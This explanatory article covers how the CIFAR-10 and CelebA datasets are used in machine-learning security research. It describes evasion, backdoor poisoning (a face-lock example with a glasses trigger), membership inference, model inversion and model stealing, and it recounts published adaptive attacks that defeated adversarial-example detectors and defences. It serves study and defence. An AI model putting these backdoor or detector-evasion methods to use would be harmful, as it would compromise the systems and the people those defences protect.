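# CIFAR-10 and CelebA in security research: what attacks tested on them show about real systems

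## What do CIFAR-10 and CelebA contain, and which attacks are tested on them?

CIFAR-10 and CelebA are public collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image models. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of animals and vehicles, each 32 pixels square, sorted into ten classes. CelebA holds 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with forty yes-or-no labels such as Smiling or Wearing Hat. Both are standard datasets in machine-learning security research for testing attacks that make a model err, tamper with its training or extract private information from it. Hardly any product in use performs CIFAR-10's classification task, so the value of an attack result on these datasets depends on how much of it carries over to the systems that people rely on.

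CIFAR-10 and CelebA were made for image recognition research, not security work. Alex Krizhevsky, at the University of Toronto, wanted the labelled pictures in CIFAR-10 to test whether a classifier (a model that assigns each image to a class) improves when it builds on features learned from millions of unlabelled images. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong created CelebA to study how to predict facial attributes. These purposes determined which pictures each dataset includes and what its labels mean.

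### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10's pictures come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman built at MIT and New York University. They searched several image search engines for the non-abstract nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English, kept up to about 3,000 results per noun and shrank every picture to 32×32 pixels. They justified the small size in *Tiny images* (Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, 2007), which reported that people recognise scenes about as well from 32×32 colour images as from multi-megapixel ones. Each picture's only label was the noun used to find it, and Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, judged such labels too unreliable for object recognition experiments.

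He and his colleagues Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton therefore paid students to clean up a small part of the collection. Each student received one class and checked all the images found under its name and the names of its subtypes, which for "ship" included cargo ship, ocean liner and frigate. Students kept an image if the class name would be high on the list of answers to "What is in this picture?", if it looked like a photograph rather than a drawing, and if it showed a single prominent example of the object. They did not reject images for an odd viewpoint or a partly hidden object. The team's written instructions explained that wrongly keeping an image was worse than wrongly discarding one. The students were paid by the hour, so they had no incentive to rush, and the Toronto team checked every label afterwards. The team also removed duplicates by measuring the pixel-by-pixel distance between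 images. The threshold was loose enough to catch re-saved copies, although later audits found some duplicates that the team had missed.

CIFAR-10 is named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which paid for it. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 6,000 images, randomly split into 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, for totals of 50,000 and 10,000. The classes do not overlap. Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the page from which researchers download it, that "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. Each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, which give the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. The full download is about 163 MB. The team collected a related dataset, CIFAR-100, in the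 same way, with 100 classes of 600 images each.

Because of the students' instructions, security tests on CIFAR-10 use only pictures that a person would name without much hesitation, with one object in each and no borderline categories. A photo-tagging service also receives pictures of pickup trucks, cartoons, and photos with several objects, such as three dogs on a sofa.

### Why MIT withdrew the parent collection

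*Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) audited several large image collections. It found that 80 Million Tiny Images had taken racist and misogynistic slurs from WordNet's nouns and used them as category names for photographs of real people. It also cited the dataset builders' estimate that 23% of the roughly 79 million images show people. According to the paper, none of these people had consented.

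Torralba, Fergus and Freeman took the dataset offline within days of the first press coverage. They posted a letter on their MIT laboratory's website on Monday, 29 June 2020, according to Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020). The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020) reproduces the core of the letter. The three apologised and traced the offensive categories to their automated collection procedure. They argued that manual inspection could not guarantee that every offensive picture would be removed, because there were 80 million images, each so small that people can have difficulty recognising its content. The withdrawal was permanent, and they asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. A case study in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) pointed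 out that the size that makes such a dataset attractive becomes the reason for scrapping it if nobody can find all the bad examples.

CIFAR-10 stayed in use. The Toronto page still offers the files, and the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry includes a note that images from the web may inadvertently contain sensitive information and that the larger collection has been retracted for this reason. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), which studies how individual training examples influence a model, used CIFAR-10 for its experiments and described it as "a standard public benchmark dataset" in a checklist item on misuse.

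There is a fair case for treating CIFAR-10 differently from 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 has ten harmless class names and no class of people, and its makers looked at every picture, which the MIT group considered unworkable for 80 million. But it has the same consent problem, since its images came from the same web searches and some may show people alongside the labelled object. Habit is probably also part of why researchers still use CIFAR-10. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites work by Peng and colleagues on how published papers used three retracted image datasets, including 80 Million Tiny Images, hundreds of times after the retractions.

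### CelebA

CelebA, short for CelebFaces Attributes, accompanied a paper at the 2015 International Conference on Computer Vision. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, first released as a preprint by Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), describes two neural networks, one that finds the face in an ordinary photograph and one that predicts attributes from it. Training such networks takes many labelled faces. CelebA supplied 202,599 images with 40 attribute labels each, or more than eight million labels, which Liu, Luo and colleagues put at twenty times the size of the largest public alternative. According to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018), they selected the images from an earlier collection called CelebFaces.

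The images show 10,177 different people, so each person appears in about 20 photographs on average; MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, the official page of the Hong Kong laboratory, gives both counts. Every image has three kinds of annotation:

- an identity, which groups together the photographs of one person;
- forty attributes, each true or false;
- five landmarks, that is, the pixel positions of the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth.

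*A Jointly Learned Deep Architecture for Facial Attribute Analysis and Face Detection* (2017) explains that CelebA is available as raw web photographs or as a version with the faces aligned and cropped. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, distributes a copy in which each image measures 218×178 pixels. Each image therefore has 116,412 colour values, about 38 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

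Some of CelebA's forty attributes name objects (Eyeglasses, Wearing Hat, Wearing Necktie), some describe hair (Bald, Bangs, Blond Hair, Goatee), and others describe the shape of the face (Oval Face, Pointy Nose, High Cheekbones). Attractive and Young call for an opinion, and Blurry describes the photograph rather than the person. A professional labelling company supplied the values, according to the 2015 paper, as quoted in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022). The accuracy of these values varies a good deal between attributes.

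The recommended split has 162,770 images for training, 19,867 for validation (choosing settings while developing a model) and 19,962 for testing. Wu and colleagues note that no person appears in more than one part. Otherwise, a model could score well on the Bald label by recognising an actor whose other photographs were in its training data. The official split does not suit a classifier that picks a person from a fixed list, because nobody in the test set appears in the training set. Researchers who want such a classifier have to divide the photographs again, with some pictures of each person in both sets. They can keep the official split for a model that only judges whether two photographs show the same person, because such a model can be tested on people absent from its training data. Two papers that both report results "on CelebA" may therefore have trained on different images for different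 tasks.

MMLAB permits only non-commercial research use of CelebA. Users may not sell the images or data derived from them, may not pass the dataset on, and may copy it only for internal use at a single site of their organisation. The laboratory can end anyone's access at any time. It does not own the photographs, which it took from the internet, and it disclaims responsibility for their content. It releases the identities only on request, although TensorFlow's current version of the dataset includes an identity number (not a name) for every image. Because these terms bar companies from training commercial products on CelebA, the model attacked in a CelebA experiment is usually one that researchers trained for the purpose.

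### The attack families

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without it, a percentage reported for an attack gives very little indication of the danger. An attacker might want a classifier to mistake a dog for a cat, know every number inside the model, and be able to adjust each pixel a little. An attacker with the same aim who can only send pictures to an online service and read the answers has a much harder task. They may try a transfer attack, in which they build the attack on their own model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target.

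Evasion means changing an input at test time so that a trained model errs. Someone might alter a banned photograph slightly, for instance, so that a social network's upload filter lets it through. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and they limit the alteration by a perturbation budget, written ε. On CIFAR-10 the budget is often 8/255 of the brightness range. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

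|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for each of the 3,072 values i, with brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1.

This allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. People can hardly see the difference. Attackers of face systems can also use cruder methods, such as holding a printed photograph up to the camera. The Hong Kong laboratory MMLAB publishes a separate dataset for that problem, *CelebA Spoof*, which adds the type of spoof, the lighting and the surroundings to CelebA's forty attributes.

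Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters part of the training data. The aim may be to damage the model generally or to cause one specific mistake. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the attacker plants during training and that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Suppose an office installs a door lock with face recognition, and a contractor who helps assemble the training photographs adds pictures of various people in green-framed glasses, all labelled as the director. The lock otherwise works normally, but it opens for anyone wearing green-framed glasses. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that have been altered, so altering 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives a rate of 1%. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images but keeps their original labels, so a person checking the data still sees a dog labelled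 as a dog. A clean-label attack on a single CIFAR-10 class can alter at most 5,000 images, a rate of 10%.

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a given example was in a model's training data. If a clinic trains a model on photographs of its patients, an attacker who finds that a neighbour's photograph was used learns that the neighbour was a patient. The attack works because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so unusually high confidence on a picture suggests that the model was trained on it.

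In model inversion, an attacker tries to recover what a model has learned. For example, an attacker with a copy of the office door's recognition model tries to produce the face of an employee he has never seen. A typical method starts with an artificial face, checks how strongly the model associates it with the target person, and repeatedly adjusts the face to raise that score. Attackers often use a generator, a second model trained on other people's photographs, to keep the result looking like a face.

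Model stealing means copying a model's behaviour by querying it. A competitor could send a few hundred thousand pictures to a paid photo-tagging service and train its own model on the returned tags. This saves the competitor the cost of labelling, and the copy can also serve as the surrogate in a transfer attack on the original.

### How researchers score an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. The early baseline on Krizhevsky's download page was trained with data augmentation (extra copies of training images with small changes such as shifts and mirroring). It had 11% test error, so its clean accuracy was 89%, or 8,900 of the 10,000 test images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest evasion attack tried within the budget. Suppose such an attack finds permitted alterations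 that make the model misclassify 5,000 of those 8,900 images. The model then classifies 3,900 correctly, for a robust accuracy of 39%. A better attack might succeed on more images, so measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low. Defences should therefore be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the defence works.

The main measure of a backdoor attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. If the model assigns 950 of 1,000 images with the trigger to that class, the ASR is 95%. Papers also report clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, because a noticeable drop would reveal the backdoor.

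The ASR also depends on which images are counted. If the target class is "airplane" and the researcher stamps the trigger on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, 1,000 of the 10,000 images are already airplanes, so a perfect classifier with no backdoor would show an ASR of 10%. Calculating the ASR on only the other 9,000 images avoids this. Some papers also use "attack success rate" for evasion or inversion, where it measures something else.

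The privacy attacks and model stealing have their own measures of success. In membership inference, if half the candidate images were in the training data, random guessing is right 50% of the time, so only accuracy above 50% counts. For inversion, researchers commonly check whether a second, separately trained classifier identifies the reconstructed face as the target person. A stolen model is often scored by the share of test images on which its prediction matches the original's.

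### What each family takes from the datasets

Each CIFAR-10 image belongs to exactly one class, which gives researchers a ready-made classification task. For CelebA, they have to construct one. They can predict a single attribute, treat each person as a class, or combine attributes. The CelebA-8 task combines three yes-or-no attributes, Heavy Makeup, Mouth Slightly Open and Smiling, into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. One class, for example, contains faces with heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and no smile.

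| Attack family | From CIFAR-10 | From CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Ten object classes; the attack pushes an image from one to another | Attributes to flip, or identities to impersonate |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Training images and labels to alter, and an object class as the target | Attributes, alone or combined into classes as in CelebA-8 |
| Membership inference | Object images that the researcher knows to be inside or outside the training data | Faces with the same known status, in a model that predicts attributes or identities |
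| Model inversion | Object classes, though "truck" has no single correct picture to recover | Identities to reconstruct, and other people's faces for training the generator |
| Model stealing | An object classifier to copy, and images to send as queries | An attribute or identity classifier to copy, and faces to send as queries |

The two datasets differ most in the inversion row. A CIFAR-10 class covers thousands of unrelated objects, so an attacker can recover at most a generic example, such as a generic truck, which harms nobody. When a CelebA class is one person, the attacker may recover that person's face.

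## Why do security researchers use small datasets, and what can a result on one prove?

Researchers use a few small datasets to test most attacks on image classifiers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, and 45 of them used CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, and Fashion-MNIST has pictures of clothing in the same format. CIFAR-10 was the most popular, with 38 papers using it, while only eight used the harder CIFAR-100. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defences against backdoors and found that over 73% were also tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

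Researchers have practical reasons for attacking models trained on such small pictures, and some of these reasons are better than others.

### The practical reasons

Attack research requires training many models. Suppose a team wants to test a backdoor with four poisoning rates, three triggers and five defences that each change how the model is trained. Testing every combination requires 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 poisoned models, plus clean ones for comparison, and repeating the runs to rule out chance requires more.

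Training a network on CIFAR-10 takes little time. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, published code that trains a network to 94% clean accuracy in 3.29 seconds on one Nvidia A100, a processor common in data centres. A standard run with ResNet-18, a widely used network, takes about five minutes. Code by Hiverge has since reached 94% in 1.98 seconds, according to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Jordan's time excludes a one-off preparation step of up to several minutes, so the fastest version saves time only over many runs. Both times are for ordinary training. Adversarial training, a defence that attacks the training images at every step and teaches the model to classify the results correctly, takes several times as long.

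Fast training also helps with statistics. Training involves random choices, so two runs of the same program produce slightly different models. According to Jordan, the accuracy of such models typically has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. A researcher who wants to confirm, at the usual 5% significance level, that some change raises average accuracy by 0.02 points over a known baseline therefore needs about

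n = (1.645 × 0.14 / 0.02)² ≈ 133 runs,

where 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at that level. At five minutes each, these runs take about 11 hours. With Jordan's code they take a little over seven minutes.

Some studies need far more models. Ilyas and colleagues (2022), whom Jordan mentions, trained three million CIFAR-10 networks to learn how the choice of training images affects a model's answers. At 34 seconds per network, that would take a single A100 more than three years. Nobody could do the same with large language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that one training run for such a model can cost millions of dollars, which makes it infeasible to train both a poisoned model and an otherwise identical clean one from scratch.

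Researchers also need ground truth, meaning correct answers to check their results against. CIFAR-10 gives them labels and an exact list of the training pictures. Someone testing a membership inference attack can check each guess against that list. They can also retrain the model without one picture and see how its output for that picture changes. Rando and colleagues contrast this with language models, whose developers rarely publish the training data. A chatbot may recount much of the plot of *Harry Potter* because its training data included the book, or because it included Wikipedia pages and reviews. An outsider therefore cannot conclude from the chatbot's answers that the book was in the training data.

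A shared dataset makes results easier to compare and lets researchers share trained models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences against evasion, offers many of its models for download. This saves work for anyone who wants to attack an existing defence. When no model or code is available, a critic has to rebuild the defence, which is much more feasible on a small dataset. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten methods they tested in 2017, because the developers had not released their code and did not provide it on request.

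An attack on a laboratory model does little harm. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that stealing a company's model, even for research, may destroy the owner's intellectual property, since the law protects such models as trade secrets. Researchers can also test membership inference on CIFAR-10 without exposing anyone's medical or financial records. Attacks on commercial services are harder to measure, because the company may change the model during the experiment, limit the number of queries and keep the training task secret. The researcher may then be unable to calculate how good the stolen copy is. Oliynyk and colleagues still recommend trying new attacks on real services, because only such tests show how dangerous the attacks are in practice.

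### What one successful attack proves

A developer who calls a classifier robust within a budget claims that no permitted change to an image will make it misclassify the image. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels. That allows as many as 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of a single picture, which is too many to test. A few defences have a mathematical proof that covers every permitted change, but the evidence for the rest is that attacks on them have failed.

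Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs to find only one way around a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failure on CIFAR-10 is enough to refute a claim that a method protects image classifiers in general, even though the dataset's images are small.

The attack must still stay within the defence's threat model. An attack that changes pixels by 30/255 is not evidence against a defence that its developers recommend only for changes up to 8/255. Athalye and colleagues therefore tested every defence under the conditions its developers had set.

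A defence that survives on CIFAR-10 supports a much narrower conclusion: it held on those images, within that budget, against those attacks. Researchers can strengthen this evidence by trying several attacks and counting an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them. Written out, the measure is

robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ minₐ c(a, xᵢ),

where N is the number of test images and c(a, xᵢ) is 1 if the model still classifies image xᵢ correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on half of the images. If they succeed on the same half, robust accuracy is 50%. If they succeed on opposite halves, it is zero, although each attack on its own would suggest 50%.

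### Ten detectors tested in 2017

Early attempts to make classifiers resist adversarial examples mostly failed, so several teams tried to detect the altered images and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors, from seven papers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first assumed that the attacker does not know a detector exists, which is the easiest case for the defender. They used their own attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a given wrong class and is stronger than the attacks many of the developers had tried.

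Several detectors that did well on MNIST failed on CIFAR-10 even against this uninformed attacker:

| Detector | Result on MNIST | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, or a second network trained to spot altered images | Catches about 98% of altered images | Catches 70%, but only if it also rejects 40% of ordinary images |
| Principal component analysis of the pixels | Catches altered images | Finds no difference between altered and ordinary images |
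| Kernel density estimation | Catches altered images | Fails |
| Dropout uncertainty | Catches 75% | Catches 95% |

The developers had not claimed that the detectors in the top row would work on CIFAR-10, but the result still shows that success on MNIST was little evidence of success elsewhere. A photo service that rejected 40% of its customers' ordinary pictures would lose most of those customers.

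Principal component analysis failed as a way to detect adversarial examples because the detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST. The technique describes each image as a mixture of standard patterns, ranked by how much the images in the dataset vary along them. Adversarial examples on MNIST contained unusually large amounts of the lowest-ranked patterns, which the detector looked for. Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the blank margin around each digit. Its pixels are almost always exactly zero in ordinary MNIST images, but an attack usually changes them slightly. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such margin, and an attacker on MNIST could avoid the effect by leaving the margin unchanged.

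Kernel density estimation flags an image as suspicious if it resembles few of the training images in the class the model assigned to it. It compares images using the features that the network computes just before its final answer. In 80% of cases on CIFAR-10, the altered image looked more typical of its assigned class than the original did of its own, so the detector could not work.

Defences do not always get weaker as the pictures get more complicated. Dropout uncertainty was an exception to the pattern, because it did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. This defence runs the same image through the network about 30 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much.

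Carlini and Wagner then defeated all ten detectors by designing an adaptive attack for each, adding a penalty for being detected to the quantity that the attack minimises. Their first adaptive attack on dropout uncertainty failed because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They realised that their formula suited this detector badly and wrote a new one that had to fool several randomly thinned networks at once. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have appeared to withstand an adaptive attack.

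They concluded that testing on MNIST alone is not enough. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test at the time, but thought better defences might eventually need testing on harder datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs whose commonly used version has 1,000 classes.

### Nine defences from one conference

The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Eight proposed defences against adversarial examples, and one proposed a way to detect them. All nine claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. The study tested six of the methods on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet and one on MNIST.

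Most strong evasion attacks rely on the gradient, a calculation that shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would push the model closer to a mistake. The attack changes the image slightly in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats the process many times. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defenses they examined worked by making the gradient useless, an effect they called obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples still existed, but the usual attacks could no longer find them.

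Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker how to alter the image. Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the real encoding to get the model's answer, but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function. This gradient was only approximate, but it was accurate enough for the attack to work. For defences that rely on randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

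They broke six of the seven methods completely and one partly. The accuracy figures below show how far some of the original results were from the truth:

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which repairs an image before classification | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
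| Random resizing and padding of the image | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Compressing or reassembling the image | ImageNet | over 60% for the best versions | 0% |

The two ImageNet defences failed as badly as the others. Their developers had tested them on larger and more varied pictures, but that did not make up for using weak attacks. A CIFAR-10 result with a well-designed adaptive attack is therefore better evidence about a defence than an ImageNet result without one.

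The thermometer team's own figures showed that its attack with full access to the model was faulty. That attack left accuracy at 80%, while a transfer attack reduced it to 67%. An attacker with full access can do everything that a transfer attacker can, so a properly designed full-access attack should never do worse. Anyone can make this comparison on a small dataset, and it applies equally to large ones.

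Adversarial training held up when Athalye and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained this way. The model's robust accuracy was 47% within a perturbation budget of about 8/255, which did not contradict the original claims. Athalye and colleagues also noted that training against one kind of small change gives limited protection against changes measured in another way, and that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult at the scale of ImageNet.

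### What a controlled comparison can show

Researchers run many experiments to find out why a model fails or resists an attack. A small dataset suits this purpose because they can change one factor, keep everything else the same, and retrain the model. Carlini and Wagner did this with a defence that reduces each MNIST image from 784 pixel values to a few dozen numbers, which was meant to leave the attacker with fewer values to manipulate.

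Reducing the images to fewer numbers made the defence's own model harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions of it with different amounts of reduction, and the best version kept only 25 numbers. An attacker had to change the images nearly three times as much to fool it as to fool the version that kept all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network, the usual type for images, was both more accurate and harder to fool without any defence. The defence had used a simpler type of network, which could have explained why it did worse, so Carlini and Wagner also tested a convolutional network with and without the reduction. Both were equally hard to fool, so they could conclude that the method did not help the kind of network that people would use.

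A comparison is less informative when two things change at once. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training reached only 30% accuracy under the new attack, while adversarial training without the encoding reached about 50%. But the thermometer team had also used a weaker attack during training, and Athalye and colleagues blamed this for the model's failure to withstand a stronger one. The gap therefore doesn't show that the encoding itself weakened the model.

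Even when a comparison identifies the cause correctly, the size of the effect may not carry over to other data. To get past the dropout uncertainty defence, an attacker had to make changes about 1.8 times as large as usual on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10. The defence did far better on CIFAR-10 by that measure of the attacker's extra effort. But the larger changes were still invisible on CIFAR-10, while on MNIST they were close to what a person would notice, so the defence did better on MNIST if the goal is to make attacks visible.

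Oliynyk and colleagues mention a model-stealing attack that copies MNIST classifiers by sending them random noise but does not work on CIFAR-10. They also warn against comparing attacks by the number of queries alone, because a more complex model or task is harder to steal. If an attacker needs 50,000 queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model, multiplying that number by a commercial service's price per query does not give a reliable estimate of the cost of copying the service.

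### Useful simplicity or habit?

Rando and colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich make the best case for simple problems, arguing that researchers learned more about attacks when the rules were clear. The standard evasion problem sets the attacker's goal, how much the attacker may change the input, and how to score the result in advance. Researchers have worked on it for about a decade and still have not solved it.

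Attacks on language models lack such rules. In a jailbreak, someone writes a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers often have another language model judge the output, though that model can be wrong or fooled. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker may write. If a company reports that its new chatbot is harder to jailbreak, outsiders have trouble telling whether the chatbot is safer or the testers failed to find the right prompts.

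Rando and colleagues accept that the pixel budget is artificial. They regard robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for security. It is necessary because a model that fails when an attacker can change pixels only slightly will also fail when the attacker has more freedom. They argue that researchers who cannot solve carefully limited problems have little hope of solving vaguer ones. They also discuss the opposing view that the move to language models is healthy because researchers are at last working on real security problems. They propose that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to improve scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it accordingly.

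*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also gives a scientific reason to study the problem. Models that outperform humans on ordinary test images can drop to the accuracy of random guessing under attack, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. This suggests that they make decisions very differently from people, which is worth knowing even if nobody ever attacks such a model in practice.

Critics worry more about what readers will conclude from the results. Abad and colleagues call MNIST and CIFAR-10 toy datasets and warn that success on them creates a false sense of security. Their criticism is compatible with most of what Rando and colleagues say, because a well-defined problem does not have to be small. For example, the rule that no pixel may change by more than 8/255 works just as well on a large photograph. The need for clear rules therefore doesn't justify using pictures as small as CIFAR-10's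 without the practical reasons, above all cost and comparability.

Comparability is a weaker reason for using small datasets than it seems, because two papers can both use CIFAR-10 and still have results that cannot sensibly be compared. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 model-stealing papers by what the attacker knows about the training data, the type of network and the model's answers, which gave 24 possible combinations. They consider two attacks comparable only if they share a combination. The largest group had at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations had none. Papers that measured whether adversarial examples made on the stolen copy also fooled the original used perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.9 of the brightness range.

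Defence software has similar problems. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) found that developers often release their tools with different assumptions about datasets, networks and file formats. They surveyed 35 defences and brought 11 into a common testing system.

Surveys like these count datasets but don't record why researchers chose them, so they can't show how much of a dataset's popularity is due to habit. But the need for comparison could keep a dataset popular after better ones appear. Oliynyk and colleagues advise researchers to test new attacks on the same datasets as earlier attacks, since the attacks can't be compared otherwise, and to try more difficult datasets as well. A team with a limited budget will probably follow the first piece of advice, because reviewers will ask for the comparison, and its paper then gives the next team another reason to use CIFAR-10.

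Poisoning and membership inference experiments often require researchers to train many models from scratch, which takes much more computing time with larger images. This is a good reason to use small datasets for those experiments, but a poor one for evasion attacks, which researchers can often test by downloading a trained model and attacking a sample of images. Athalye and colleagues used 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet test images to show that two published defences did not work.

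## Do CIFAR-10 robustness figures hold for new and larger images?

A CIFAR-10 robustness figure measures how well a model did on 10,000 specific images, each 32 by 32 pixels. People who want to use the model, or the method behind it, will have other images, most of them much larger. The percentage may fall on those images, but on the evidence so far, the ranking of models carries over much better.

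### A second test set for CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a new test set meant to be as similar to the old one as possible. They traced every CIFAR-10 picture to its original in 80 Million Tiny Images, which MIT had not yet withdrawn, to learn which search noun it came from. They kept the 25 most common nouns for each class, and these 250 nouns cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. Matching the nouns was important because their mixture is peculiar. The most common noun in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of passenger jets would have been a different test.

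One researcher picked about 9,000 candidate images, following the written instructions Krizhevsky had given the Toronto students. Another checked them, as the Toronto team had done. They then drew about 2,000 images at random, keeping the nouns in the same proportions as in CIFAR-10, and removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was finished, so the results could not influence the selection. They released the set as CIFAR-10.1.

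All 30 models in the 2018 study did worse on the new images, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. The team repeated the work with a slightly revised set and some newer models in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Some of the results were:

| Model | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on the new test set | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
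| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best model) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| Cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

The new accuracy follows the old one closely. Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%,

so a model that is one point better on the old images is about 1.7 points better on the new ones. The ranking hardly changed, and in the 2018 study no model moved by more than four places.

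Chance does not explain the fall, because the margin of error on the new set was only about 1.2 points. Retuning one model's training settings raised its accuracy by about 0.6 points. The latest models lost the least accuracy, which suggests that the fall did not come from researchers spending almost a decade choosing designs that scored well on the same 10,000 images. If it had, the latest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of selection. Adding half of the new images to the training data barely helped either, with accuracy on the other half at 85.1% and 85.4% in two trials, compared with 84.9% before.

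Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images are slightly harder, though they had tried to avoid this. When they built a new ImageNet test set in a similar way, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Keeping only the easiest candidate images brought accuracy almost exactly back to the original levels. Small decisions about which pictures to keep can therefore change a model's accuracy by more than ten points.

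These tests measured only clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without an attack. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because a picture that the model gets wrong before any attack already counts as a failure. A model with 94% clean accuracy would have about 86% on the new set if it followed the fitted line, and its robust accuracy there could be no higher. This estimate is rough because the line was fitted to models without adversarial training.

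### Duplicates and wrong labels

Some CIFAR-10 test images are nearly the same as training images, which makes them easier to classify than new pictures. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) used a trained network to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row in which the two images looked different. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate elsewhere in the test set. None was an exact copy. Most were the same photograph with a different crop, colour or scale.

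Recht and colleagues counted about 800 such images. They compared each test image with its ten nearest neighbours under two measures of similarity and counted pairs that showed the same object in the same pose. Most models classify 99% to 100% of these images correctly, but Recht and colleagues calculated that this explains at most one percentage point of the fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1.

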